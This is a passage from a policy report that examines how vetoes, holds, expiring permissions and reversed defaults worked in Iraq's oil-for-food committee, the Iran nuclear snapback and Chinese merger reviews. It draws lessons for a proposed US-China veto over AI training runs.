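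In Bosnia, the Europeans controlled the substitute, so it weakened the American threat. The substitute in Syria strengthened Russia's position because it gave Assad much of the control that Russia had been seeking for him. Anyone assessing a compute veto would likewise have to ask who controls the outside option. For example, chips that the agreement does not cover help an American developer if they are in Texas, but not if they are in a data centre whose owner is controlled by the Chinese government.

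The aid operation's new permission also ran out after six months, and the Syrian government, a party to the war, now decided whether to renew it.

### Two kinds of time limit

A proposal for a compute veto could contain two different time limits. An expiring permission limits how long an approval lasts, and a decision deadline limits how long the keyholder may take to answer a request. The two can have opposite effects on a state that wants to use its veto as leverage, even though both sound like safeguards against abuse.

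When a permission expires, whoever relies on it has to bargain for renewal and may face a demand that nobody could have foreseen at the first approval. The Bosnian police mission, for example, began before governments had agreed to create the ICC. Similarly, a rival that accepts an AI agreement's safety terms today might have a new grievance over tariffs by the next renewal. Shorter terms give the rival more chances to make such demands, so chip rules that expired every three months would give it four a year.

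A decision deadline can weaken the keyholder's leverage, but only if silence counts as approval. The keyholder then has to refuse openly to block a training run. Without that rule, it could leave a request unanswered, as inspectors could under MIRI's draft treaty, while its diplomats ask for an unrelated concession. If silence counts as refusal, a deadline gives the developer an earlier answer but little protection.

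Default approval does not stop a keyholder that is willing to refuse openly. In 2023, Russia broke the silence procedure within a day. It then cast its veto even though this would trigger a formal General Assembly meeting where it would have to defend itself. A deadline is most useful against a government that wants the benefits of refusing without admitting that it has refused.

The Kosovo mandate and the first American drafts on the ICC suggest a stronger protection, which is letting a permission continue until there is a decision to end it. A veto then protects the activity instead of threatening it. Negotiators later applied a similar reversal to sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal. For AI, however, it would be dangerous to let the state doing the training veto a decision to stop. A model might prove unsafe after approval, and its developer's government might be the least willing to admit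 it.

An expiry date is useful because it lets governments review an arrangement they accepted in a hurry, or tighten terms that new evidence shows were too loose. The 2021 resolution on Syria made the extension depend on a report, which offered some of that review without the risk of another veto. The same method could extend permission for an AI system if inspectors reported on its safety. Pressure would shift to whoever wrote the report, but Beijing would no longer get a new vote each time.

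## Case-by-case approval of Iraq's imports, 1990 to 2003

The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq in 1990, and until 2003 a committee of diplomats decided which goods to let in. Iraq needed consent for individual purchases, from medicine to electrical equipment, while the missions in Bosnia and Syria needed the Council's consent once or twice a year. Iraq is therefore the closest case to a body that would approve AI training runs one at a time.

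### How a contract passed

The Council imposed the ban in Resolution 661, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It also created the 661 Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sat, to supervise the ban. Within two weeks the committee had decided to act only by consensus. An elected member such as Norway could therefore block a decision alone, which it could not do in the Council.

The fullest account of the 661 Committee's work is the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). Secretary-General Kofi Annan had set up the inquiry after allegations of corruption, with the former American central banker Paul Volcker as its head. The report found that the five permanent members of the Security Council dominated the 661 Committee despite its consensus rule. A former chairman of the 661 Committee recalled that only they had any political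 leverage, and that his role was to bridge the gaps between them.

The committee's workload grew greatly when the oil-for-food programme began in 1996. Iraq could now sell oil, but buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and Iraq could spend the money only on goods the UN had cleared. Over seven years Iraq sold more than $64 billion of oil, and about $34.5 billion of that paid for goods for central and southern Iraq.

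A supplier signed a contract with an Iraqi ministry. The supplier's own government passed the contract to UN officials, who checked the paperwork and circulated it to the committee. A contract for food or medicine was approved if no member objected within two days. For other goods, members had seven days to object. Inspectors checked the shipment at the Iraqi border, and the supplier was paid from the UN account.

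A member that objected could block the contract outright or place a "hold" on it, usually while it asked for more information. The short deadlines applied only to making the objection. A contract could proceed if no member objected in the first week, but a contract on hold stayed there while the objecting government delayed its reply. In October 2001 UN officials were keeping a list of contracts on which the objecting government had owed them a reply for more than 75 days.

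### Five billion dollars on hold

In March 2000, Annan estimated that American holds were keeping $1.7 billion of goods out of Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Under Pressure, U.S. Agrees to Lift Some Curbs on Iraq*. That November, the British minister Peter Hain put the value of all the committee's holds at about $2.2 billion, in a parliamentary answer printed in Hansard (2000). By May 2001 the total was $3.7 billion, according to UN News' *Iraq*, and members had held an electricity contract worth $147 million in the week before that report.

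The UN publicly criticised Washington in January 2002 for an "unprecedented surge" in holds (Hoyos, 2002, *US criticised over Iraq relief contracts*). Holds peaked at about $5.3 billion around the beginning of March, covering more than 2,000 contracts, according to the United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002). The United Nations had reported in February that it had approved contracts worth $31.8 billion since the programme began, so members were holding about one dollar's worth of goods for every six they had let through.

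American and British officials told the Independent Inquiry Committee that the United States had placed about 90 percent of the holds and Britain about 10 percent. The Netherlands, Norway and Syria never placed any. One reason for the difference was that the United States and Britain had more staff to review contracts. Washington sent every application to the State, Defense and Energy departments and to its intelligence agencies, and Britain did something similar. Germany and Japan also studied the contracts closely when they had seats, but most members relied on the Americans and the British to find problems, so their failure to object was poor evidence that a contract was safe.

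Members usually placed holds because the goods were "dual-use", meaning civilian goods that Iraq could also use for military purposes. They also cited missing technical details and sellers they suspected of being fronts for the Iraqi government.

Critics, including France, Russia and China, replied that the holds were hurting ordinary Iraqis. The 410 held applications that Washington released in June 2001 included goods for farming, schools, health, housing and water supply, according to UN News' *Iraq* (2001). Washington had also held $34,000 worth of Chinese cable because it might be used in chemical or biological weapons. One American official acknowledged to the Independent Inquiry Committee that Washington defined dual use more broadly than other governments did. A Dutch official suspected that Washington's real aim was to bring down Saddam Hussein, while a Portuguese official considered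 the holds restrictive but not arbitrary or malicious.

The worry had a basis, because Iraqi leaders often told civilian ministries to order goods for the defence ministry, the weapons industry and the intelligence service, which could not legally use the programme. Trucks were the most common example. A truck that can deliver grain can also carry troops, and technical detail in the contract cannot establish which it will do. Iraq also caused some of the delay. Hain said its bureaucracy was holding back $1.1 billion of goods the committee had already approved.

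Gordon (2024) argues that the sanctions did so much damage largely because outsiders could barely see the procedures behind them, including the holds and the consensus rule. A veto in the Security Council is public, but a diplomat could place a hold just by sending a message to a UN office about a contract the public had never heard of.

### Releasing holds to win votes

In 2001 the new Bush administration wanted to replace the sanctions with "smart sanctions". Under the proposal, Iraq could import most civilian goods freely but would face tighter controls on a list of dual-use items. Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto the change, and three of them, China, Russia and France, had companies whose contracts Washington had put on hold.

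On 1 June 2001, Russia stopped opposing a resolution that committed the Council to working out a new system of sanctions. The same day, the United States said it would release contracts worth $800 million, or $703.5 million by the UN's count. More than $200 million of this was for companies from Russia, China, France and Tunisia, which was then an elected member of the Council. In the last week of June, the United States released more than $80 million in Chinese contracts, most of it on 28 June. On 29 June, China, the United States, Britain and France announced that they had agreed on the list. Lynch (2001) reported this in the Washington Post article *Trade Deal Won Chinese Support*, drawing on diplomats and internal UN records.

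China's deputy ambassador, Shen Guofang, said afterwards that the United States had "promised to take care of some of our concerns". A senior American official told Lynch that "there wasn't a quid pro quo", but the administration acknowledged that it had relaxed the holds partly to win support for the new sanctions. The documents, the timing and that admission are strong evidence that Washington used the releases to gain votes.

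There is much less evidence that it had placed the holds to trade them later. Their value had passed $2 billion before George W. Bush took office, and they covered far more contracts than anyone would need for bargaining. Most of the money released on 1 June was also for companies outside the four countries Lynch singled out.

The largest Chinese contract, a $28 million order for mobile telephone equipment from Huawei, is the hardest to explain as routine. Months earlier, the Pentagon had accused Huawei of helping to connect Iraq's anti-aircraft batteries with fibre-optic cable. American officials said that their experts had assessed the risk before they released the contract. That assessment would then have ended, by coincidence, a day before China agreed to the list. If the risk remained, the United States gave up some security for China's support.

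Russia threatened to veto the reform, and the Council extended the old programme in early July instead. Iraq had stopped taking part in the programme in protest at the proposed reform, and resumed on 10 July after the reform failed (Arms Control Association, 2001).

The United States then turned to Russia. At the end of 2001 it had about $860 million in Russian contracts on hold. It promised in December to release more than $200 million of them, and on 9 January it released a $147 million deal with the power company Technopromexport. *Russia is Top Iraqi Importer* (Lynch, 2002) reported that the United States also made clear that Russian contracts would move faster if Russia accepted the list.

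Negotiators discussed the frozen contracts and the list in the same talks, according to Agence France-Presse's *US Team In Russia For Talks On Iraqi Sanctions* (2002). On 28 March they agreed on the list, and the United States agreed to unblock more than $700 million of the $860 million in frozen contracts (Jamestown Foundation, *New Sanctions Proposal on Iraq Gets a Boost*). The American negotiator, John Wolf, insisted that the freeze had never been political.

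The $700 million is harder to interpret than the Chinese releases. The new rules would let through anything not on the list, so once the two governments had agreed on the list, many Russian contracts would have become legal anyway. The January release is better evidence of a trade, because the old rules were still in force and the two governments had not yet agreed.

In both years the bargaining was confined to Iraq sanctions, much as most of the Syrian bargaining was confined to aid. But Washington had placed holds on goods such as generators because they might help Iraq build weapons, and it was lifting some of those holds to win Russia's vote, which had no bearing on that risk.

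The holds also gave Washington leverage in bargaining with the sellers' governments, although the sanctions were aimed at Iraq, the buyer. The controls on chip shipments in MIRI's draft treaty would create a similar opportunity. If China blocked a shipment from Taiwan to Texas, it would put pressure on the Taiwanese seller as well as the American buyer.

### Iraq's counter-offer

Iraq was competing for the same Security Council votes. The UN had let it choose its own customers and suppliers, and Iraqi officials told the Independent Inquiry Committee that they favoured companies from countries sympathetic to ending the sanctions, above all Council members.

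| Companies from | Oil bought from Iraq | Goods sold to Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $19.3 billion | $3.8 billion |
| China | $4.9 billion | $1.7 billion |
| France | $4.4 billion | $3.0 billion |

The Chinese oil figure includes purchases by a state company's subsidiary in London. American and British companies together sold Iraq only $406.5 million in goods. These figures may exaggerate the favouritism, because firms from unpopular countries sometimes traded through subsidiaries in popular ones. More than a third of the oil ended up in the United States, regardless of who bought it first.

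Iraq also threatened friendly countries. Days after the March agreement, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz warned visiting Russian lawmakers that their country's trade under the programme could fall by more than half if Russia backed the American plan. Russian companies had reportedly signed $2 billion in contracts in that six-month phase alone. France had already lost business over policies Iraq disliked, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Lawmakers Get an Earful in Baghdad*.

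On these figures Iraq had offered Russia more than the United States had, with the promise of much larger oil projects. Yet Russia voted for the American plan in May, so the contracts can't be the whole explanation. Relations between Moscow and Washington had improved after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Analysts quoted in *US and Russia* (Baker 2002) thought that Russia hoped to delay an American attack on Iraq, or to make sure that whoever governed Iraq afterwards would honour the country's obligations to Moscow, which included a debt of about $7 billion.

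Iraq's threats may even have backfired. In December 2002, Iraq cancelled a contract with the Russian oil company Lukoil. A CIA brief described the cancellation as possible pressure before the Security Council discussed Iraq's weapons. A Russian government spokesman responded that Russia had lost one of its main reasons for opposing a war.

Iraq could use its money to encourage Russia to block a resolution, but not to free any contract that Washington was holding, because one objection was enough to hold up a contract. A country that needs every veto holder's approval therefore gains little by winning over the friendliest one.

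### From a list of safe goods to a list of dangerous ones

The Council reformed the approval procedure twice. Each time it took some contracts away from the diplomats and gave them to UN officials.

| Rules | Contracts the committee had to review | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 1999 | All of them | – |
| Resolution 1284, December 1999 | Any with goods not on a "green list" | UN officials approved them |
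| Resolution 1409, May 2002 | Only those with goods on the Goods Review List | UN officials approved them after a technical check |

Under Resolution 1284, the committee drew up lists of goods with no foreseeable military use, such as food and medicine. UN officials could approve contracts for listed goods and only had to notify the committee's members. Contracts for other goods still went to the committee.

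Holds roughly tripled between March 2000 and March 2002 despite the list of obviously harmless goods. This was partly because the same resolution removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales, which gave it far more money to spend. But the list also left disputed goods, such as electrical equipment and vehicles, subject to holds. MIRI's list of approved training techniques would help even less, since a developer that used only those techniques would still need both inspectors' signatures.

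Resolution 1409 made Iraq's imports legal by default. Only items on the Goods Review List, which ran to about 300 pages, still needed the committee's approval, and weapons and other military items were prohibited. All fifteen Security Council members voted for the resolution on 14 May 2002, though Syria had delayed the vote for several days (PBS, 2002).

An application now went first to UN officials, who checked that it was complete. Experts from the UN weapons inspectorate, UNMOVIC, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency then had ten working days to look for items on the list. If they found none, the contract was approved without any diplomat having to agree. If they found one, it went to the committee, where a member could still object.

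The experts had to decide only whether a particular model of truck was on the list, while a diplomat could ask whether Iraq might misuse it, which was always possible. Governments still had the political argument, but they had it once, over the wording of the list, instead of thousands of times over individual contracts. Agreeing on the wording took them about a year, and the United States had to release many contracts along the way.

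Contracts already on hold went through the new procedure, except those that members had held because the goods were on an older list of dual-use items. By early July the experts had cleared only 14 contracts worth $7.62 million, according to UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002), out of a backlog of more than $5 billion. A UN official later told the Independent Inquiry Committee that many more followed.

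### What the list could not catch

Members could no longer stop a contract for a reason the list did not cover. They could ask for copies of approved contracts within three working days, but only "for information purposes". If they disliked a contract, they could at most object in principle, hoping to prevent the next one.

That mattered because some of the old objections had nothing to do with the goods. The United States had put contracts on hold when it suspected the seller was an Iraqi front company, and a list of dangerous equipment does not identify dishonest sellers. A list of dangerous training methods would have a similar gap, and would also miss any method researchers invented after governments agreed on the list.

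The most expensive abuse began in 2000, when Iraq started demanding that suppliers secretly return a share of each payment, commonly 10 percent. Suppliers inflated their prices to cover it. The United States had foreseen something like this and in 1996 proposed that contract examiners compare prices with the world market and look for fraud, but the final rules gave UN officials a narrower task.

Members had barely used their power to prevent kickbacks even before Resolution 1409, so the resolution was not to blame for them. UN officials reported a number of suspiciously expensive contracts to the sanctions committee, but the Independent Inquiry Committee found only one that a member appeared to have held because of its price. A British official explained that his government was already under attack for its dual-use holds, and that holding a contract over price alone was "politically impossible".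 The US Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, likewise found in *United Nations*, its 2006 study of the programme's lessons, that the reviews had concentrated on dual-use goods.

A broad right to object therefore gave less protection than it seemed to. Each hold made the other members less patient, and Washington and London used their holds against the danger they cared about most.

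The United States and Britain did put delay to one good use, against an illegal fee that Iraq was charging its customers on each barrel of oil. Buyers could afford the fee because the official price was low enough to leave them a margin. The 661 Committee could not agree on a response, so from the autumn of 2001 the two countries withheld their approval of each month's price until the month was nearly over, and then accepted it only if it matched actual market prices. That left buyers little margin to pay the fee, and Iraq stopped collecting it in September 2002. The tactic also made Iraqi oil harder to sell, and oil sales paid for Iraq's imports of food and medicine.

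## The Iran nuclear deal: Russia's 2022 demand and the reversed veto

Washington could freeze Iraq's contracts because they needed its consent to proceed. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal reversed that default, so that UN sanctions on Iran would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Three European governments used this rule in 2025. In 2022, Russia had put more familiar pressure on the deal by bringing up the sanctions it faced over Ukraine.

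The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In 2021 the remaining parties opened talks in Vienna to revive the deal, and the United States took part indirectly.

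### Russia asks for written guarantees

The talks seemed almost finished after eleven months, according to Atalayar's *Lavrov says that the US guaranteed that sanctions will not affect*. The other governments needed Russia's help to carry out an agreement. Under the original deal, Russia had taken most of Iran's enriched uranium out of the country, and it supplied Iran's only nuclear power plant, at Bushehr.

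Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Western governments responded with heavy sanctions. On 5 March the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the sanctions had created a "problem" for the Iran deal (Reuters, *Russia says West's sanctions create a 'problem' for Iran nuclear deal*, 2022). He wanted a written guarantee, at least from the US secretary of state, that the sanctions would not "in any way harm" Russia's trade, investment and military-technical cooperation with Iran (The Moscow Times, 2022). "Military-technical cooperation" is the usual Russian term for arms sales and related services.

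The demand covered far more than nuclear work. A sanctioned Russian bank or weapons maker could have claimed protection for anything it did with an Iranian partner. The State Department replied that the new sanctions were "unrelated" to the nuclear deal and should not affect it, DW reported. Western governments called the demand unacceptable, and Washington insisted it would not agree to it, according to Hafezi and Pamuk of Reuters.

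On 11 March the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, paused the talks, though he said a final text was "essentially ready and on the table" (quoted by the energy newsletter MEES). Four days later Lavrov announced that Russia had received the written guarantees it had demanded, in the text of the agreement. They protected the projects provided for in the nuclear deal, which Lavrov said included Russia's work at Bushehr, according to Dawn's *Russia says it has secured US guarantees on Iran N-deal* (2022). Axios' *Lavrov says Russia received "written guarantees" over Iran deal* (2022) noted that he might be backing down.

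He probably was. The guarantee he described on 15 March left out most of the trade he had asked Washington to protect on 5 March. It also required Washington to give up very little, since the United States was willing to exempt the nuclear projects from its sanctions even without a revived deal. It renewed waivers for some of them that August (United Nations, 2022).

Russia never got to use the guarantee, because the governments never adopted the text. Iran wanted the United States to remove the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, from its list of terrorist organisations. It also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to close an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. By the autumn, the talks had broken down over such disputes, not over Russia's trade.

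### Self-protection that grew into a larger demand

Lavrov had a legitimate concern. Sanctions could have cut a Russian company off from the banks, insurers and transport it needed to ship uranium as the deal required. Any government in Russia's position would have wanted to settle this before signing.

But the first demand has most of the features of hold-up. The other governments had spent eleven months on a text that needed Russia's cooperation before Russia raised a dispute that had not existed when they started. Russia also had little reason to hurry, because a revived deal would have brought more Iranian oil onto the market and pushed down the price of Russia's own exports.

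Russia dropped its objection once it had protection for the nuclear projects, even though the wider sanctions stayed in place. If we judge a keyholder's motives by what changes its mind, the legitimate concern about those projects is enough to explain Russia's final position. It doesn't show what Lavrov wanted at first, and he had every reason to describe a retreat as a success. He may have sought a wider exemption from the Ukraine sanctions and failed, or he may have asked for too much so that he could settle for less.

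Russia's leverage was weak for two reasons. First, a general exemption would have damaged the sanctions over Ukraine, which mattered more to Washington than the Iran deal did. The sensible answer was to refuse, as in the example where keeping an arms sale is worth more than the training run. Second, Russia was delaying sanctions relief for its own partner, Iran. Nada, of The Iran Primer, reports that Iran's foreign minister stood beside Lavrov on 15 March and said there was "no link" between Ukraine and the Vienna talks.

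A Chinese keyholder could raise a similar mix of concerns. Chinese inspectors in Texas would need visas, bank accounts and equipment, and American sanctions or export controls might interfere. China could reasonably ask for exemptions that let its inspectors work. It could also go much further and ask for an end to sanctions on every company that supplied the inspectors. Governments could limit such demands by writing the necessary exemptions into the original agreement.

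### How the snapback works

Under the Security Council's normal rules, Russia or China could have vetoed restoring sanctions on Iran once they had been lifted. If Iran had then broken its promises, Western governments would have needed Moscow's consent to respond through the UN, and Moscow could have asked for something in exchange.

The solution is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which all fifteen members supported on 20 July 2015. Diplomats call it the "snapback", and it works as follows:

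1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of another party's commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one in the first ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. That resolution needs the usual nine votes and no veto.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions apply again when the 30 days are over.

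A Russian veto would not help Iran under this procedure, because it would block the resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. A single American, British or French veto is enough to restore them. Britain, for example, could file a complaint and then veto the resolution, even if the other fourteen members disagreed.

The drafters could accept such a one-sided rule because only Iran took on new limits on its nuclear programme, so everyone knew which government the others would accuse. Western governments would not have lifted the sanctions without a way to restore them, and Iran wanted them lifted. Russia and China lost the power to protect Iran only temporarily. The resolution was to expire after ten years, and the Iranian nuclear issue would then leave the Council's agenda, according to the United Nations account of the vote.

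Only a participant in the deal could trigger the snapback by filing a complaint. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the Trump administration tried to do so. Most of the Security Council, including Britain and France, held that the United States had lost that right, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The snapback was therefore automatic only if enough governments accepted that it had been started properly.

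### The European complaint of 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany threatened to use the snapback. The resolution would expire on 18 October, so they had to complain by mid-September or lose that power.

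The Europeans offered to postpone that date if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Russia, expecting a complaint, circulated a draft on 24 August that would extend the deal by six months, according to Security Council Report (2025). The Europeans filed their complaint four days later.

On 8 September South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Iran and the IAEA agreed the next day on how inspections might resume, but the Europeans wanted more. The Council voted twice that month, with the same result each time.

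| Date | What the resolution would have done | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Kept UN sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September | Extended the deal by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour both times, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. In the first debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the American representative explained that the sanctions would return on 27 September without any further action by the Council. They returned that evening in New York, when it was already the 28th in Europe.

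The first resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a Western veto. Still, the rule changed the outcome. If the Council had voted under its usual procedure on a proposal to restore the sanctions, and no member had changed its position, the proposal would have received exactly the nine votes it needed. But Russia and China would have vetoed it, and Iran would have stayed free of UN sanctions.

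The snapback also gave the Europeans leverage. Russia's ambassador called their conduct "clumsy blackmail", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. France's ambassador described information about the missing uranium as a "minimal demand". All three European conditions concerned the nuclear dispute, so the Europeans were bargaining over the subject of the agreement. European governments also resented Iran for supplying drones for Russia's war in Ukraine, but they did not make that a public condition.

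Britain's representative told the Council that a notification from a participant was enough to trigger the procedure, and the complaint has to state only what that participant believes. A European government that cared more about Iran's drone shipments than its uranium could therefore have filed the same complaint and quietly offered to drop it if the shipments ended. Iran's nuclear violations would have given that government an excellent pretext.

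### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China argue that the Europeans had no right to complain. According to a United Nations (2025) report, Iran had made the same argument in a July letter, which said the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal. On this view, the resolution expired as planned on 18 October 2025, ending the last of the sanctions.

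The text better supports the Europeans' reading. It requires a notification by a participant, and Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. It does not require the complaining government to have complied with the deal itself. But the Council has no court to settle the question, and two permanent members can act on their own reading.

RFE/RL (2025) reported on the day the sanctions returned that Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could rebuild the panel of experts that used to monitor violations. By that standard, the snapback has failed so far. It formally revived a sanctions committee and its panel, but making them work required new decisions, most of which needed the consent of Russia and China.

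| Decision | What it required | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the sanctions | No vote to keep them lifted | Restored in September 2025 |
| Appointing the experts | Consensus | Never appointed |
| Updating the list of sanctioned people and companies | Consensus | Blocked |
| Choosing a chair for the committee | Agreement in the Council | No chair by mid-September |
| Holding a meeting on the sanctions | Nine votes, with no veto | Held in March and June |
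| Renewing the experts' mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed in September |

Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the dispute through the spring. Russia and China blocked the Council's whole programme for March because the United States, as Council president, had scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. No member can veto a procedural decision, so the briefing went ahead on 12 March after a vote of 11 to 2. The Council then adopted its programme. In April, Russia and China rejected the UN's candidates for the panel and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list.

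The dispute spread to committees unrelated to Iran. By August the Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees in 2026, a record delay according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* pointed out that the panel, unlike the committee, had a fixed term. On 17 September 2026, nine days before the panel's mandate ran out, eleven members voted to renew it, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The sanctions stayed in force, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The reversed veto had protected the sanctions but did not cover the panel that was supposed to watch for violations.

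The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said that Russia and China wanted to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran. The United States says that Russia sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored sanctions (VOA). If that is true, Russia does have something to hide, though it denies that those sanctions exist.

After the veto, the American delegation said it would concentrate on finding a chair and updating the list (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). By 1 October it was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). The United States and its allies had already set up their own monitoring team for North Korea after Russia ended the UN's monitoring in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence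 but cannot make China or Russia act on it.

The snapback has not brought Iran back into compliance either. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council for failing to meet its obligations to inspectors, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. Iran still refused access to the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The sanctions may not be the only reason, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026 and Iran said the damage made safe access impossible.

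The power to block had moved again by June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war and negotiate. Iran wanted economic relief in return. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as 'snapback' divide clouds path* (2026) explained that any such relief depended on the divided Council. Now that the sanctions are back, lifting them takes a new resolution, and Britain or France could veto one that the United States had promised Iran. Russia and China would have to vote to lift sanctions that they say ended in 2025. The talks had stalled by the autumn, so nobody has yet had to resolve these problems.

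### Reversing the default for a training run

Governments could copy the snapback in an AI agreement in two opposite ways. In one version, a training run would have to stop 30 days after a complaint unless both governments agreed to let it continue. China could then complain about an American run and refuse to agree, which would give it the same leverage as an ordinary veto. The 30 days would help only a developer who could finish the run in that time, and frontier runs often last longer.

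In the other version, an approved run would continue by default, like the UN mission in Kosovo, and stop only if both governments agreed. That would remove China's leverage, but Washington could then shield a dangerous run, as Russia once hoped to shield Iran.

The Iran deal's drafters could choose between these risks because they knew which side they wanted to restrain. Under a US-China agreement, each government could both make accusations and face them. If either could stop the other's training runs by complaining, the two would again have a reciprocal veto, and each could respond to a complaint by filing its own.

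Even after the deadline passes, UN sanctions work only if customs officers, banks and ministries in many countries apply them, and Russia and China decline to. A ban on AI training that relied on national officials would have the same weakness. Chips that locked themselves when an approval expired would not need officials to act, so a complaint could harm an American developer more than the snapback harmed Iran.

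Rules that favour the developer can fail in the same way. Suppose a treaty treats a run as approved if Beijing has not objected within 30 days, but the chips still need Beijing's signature to start. Beijing could say that the request was incomplete and the 30 days had never begun, much as Russia says that the Europeans never validly triggered the snapback. The American company would have a good legal argument but could not start the run. The default would work only if it were built into the chips as well as written into the treaty.

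## Merger approvals and export licences between the United States and China, 2018 to 2026

Chinese merger law already has a default approval much like the one in that example. The regulator has at most 180 days to review a merger, and if it misses the deadline, the companies may go ahead. Yet some American companies have waited more than a year for an answer, because the regulator can pause the review period or have it restarted.

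The United States and China are the two states most likely to hold compute vetoes, and each can already block some of the other's business. China reviews large American mergers and licenses exports of rare earths. The United States licenses exports of AI chips and chip-design software. In 2025 the two governments withheld several of these approvals from each other, then each restored approvals in return for the other doing the same.

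### How China's merger clock works

A merger between two foreign companies needs Chinese clearance if they sell enough in China. One test, described by the National Law Review, is met if the merging companies together had more than 4 billion yuan of Chinese sales in the previous year and at least two of them had more than 800 million yuan each. Companies could complete the deal abroad without clearance, but they would put their Chinese business at risk.

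According to China Briefing's *What Has Changed in China's Amended Anti-Monopoly Law?*, the regulator can also demand a filing for a smaller deal if there is evidence that it could restrict competition. This gives officials considerable discretion over which mergers they review.

The 180 days are divided into phases of 30, 90 and 60 days. According to ION Analytics, when officials needed longer, they used to ask the companies to withdraw and refile their application, which started a new 180 days. Lawyers call this "pull and refile". Companies could refuse, but they then risked a formal ban on the merger, so the default approval protected only companies willing to provoke the regulator.

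Amendments that took effect in 2022 let the regulator stop the clock instead. Financier Worldwide's *Sharper teeth for the PRC* lists three grounds:

- the companies have not supplied information that the regulator requested;
- new facts have come up that affect the review;
- the companies' proposed remedies need more study, and the companies ask for a suspension.

A company that wants approval is unlikely to refuse to request a suspension under the last ground, even though the request appears voluntary. Conventus Law notes that the law sets no maximum length for a suspension.

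According to Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus*, China's merger regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), suspended the review period for the airline group ANA's purchase of Nippon Cargo Airlines for 17 months. It approved the purchase 11 days after lifting the suspension. Both companies are Japanese, so a long suspension is not in itself evidence of pressure on Washington.

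If Beijing had a similar power to stop the clock on AI training runs, it could extend a 30-day limit until a trade dispute ended.

### Qualcomm's bid for NXP

In October 2016, Qualcomm, an American designer of mobile phone chips, announced it would buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP. The price eventually reached $44 billion. The deal needed approval in nine jurisdictions, and by January 2018 only China's was missing. Qualcomm could not go ahead without it because nearly two-thirds of its revenue came from China, according to Knight's *Qualcomm terminates NXP bid after failing to gain approval from China*.

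In April 2018 China's commerce ministry asked Qualcomm and NXP to withdraw and refile their application for approval of Qualcomm's purchase of NXP. The companies did so and moved their own deadline for completing the purchase from 25 April to 25 July, according to a Qualcomm press release (2018). Caixin Global's *China Casts Doubt on Greenlighting Qualcomm-NXP Deal Before Deadline* (2018) quoted a ministry spokesman who said that the deal could damage competition and that officials needed "a huge amount of time to investigate". The new 180-day review could last until October, so the ministry could let the July deadline pass without being late under Chinese law.

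Relations between the two governments were deteriorating, and that same month the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts. The dispute eased in May, when Meyer (2018), in *The World's Biggest Ever Semiconductor Merger May Be Back on Track*, relayed reports that China was about to approve the purchase. In July the United States lifted the ZTE ban but imposed 25 percent tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China retaliated.

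China's regulator let the deadline pass without approving or refusing Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, according to *China's Silence Sounds Death Knell for Qualcomm's NXP Deal* (Guo, 2018). Qualcomm gave up the purchase and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

China denied any connection with the tariffs. Gao Feng, the commerce ministry's spokesman, said the case was a matter of anti-monopoly enforcement and had "nothing to do with Chinese-U.S. trade friction", PYMNTS reported. SAMR, which had taken over merger reviews that year, said Qualcomm's latest plan did not resolve the competition problems. It added that it still hoped to find a solution "within the review period", according to Agence France-Presse's *China dodges blame for Qualcomm-NXP merger demise* (2018). By SAMR's count, that period had not ended when the companies ran out of time.

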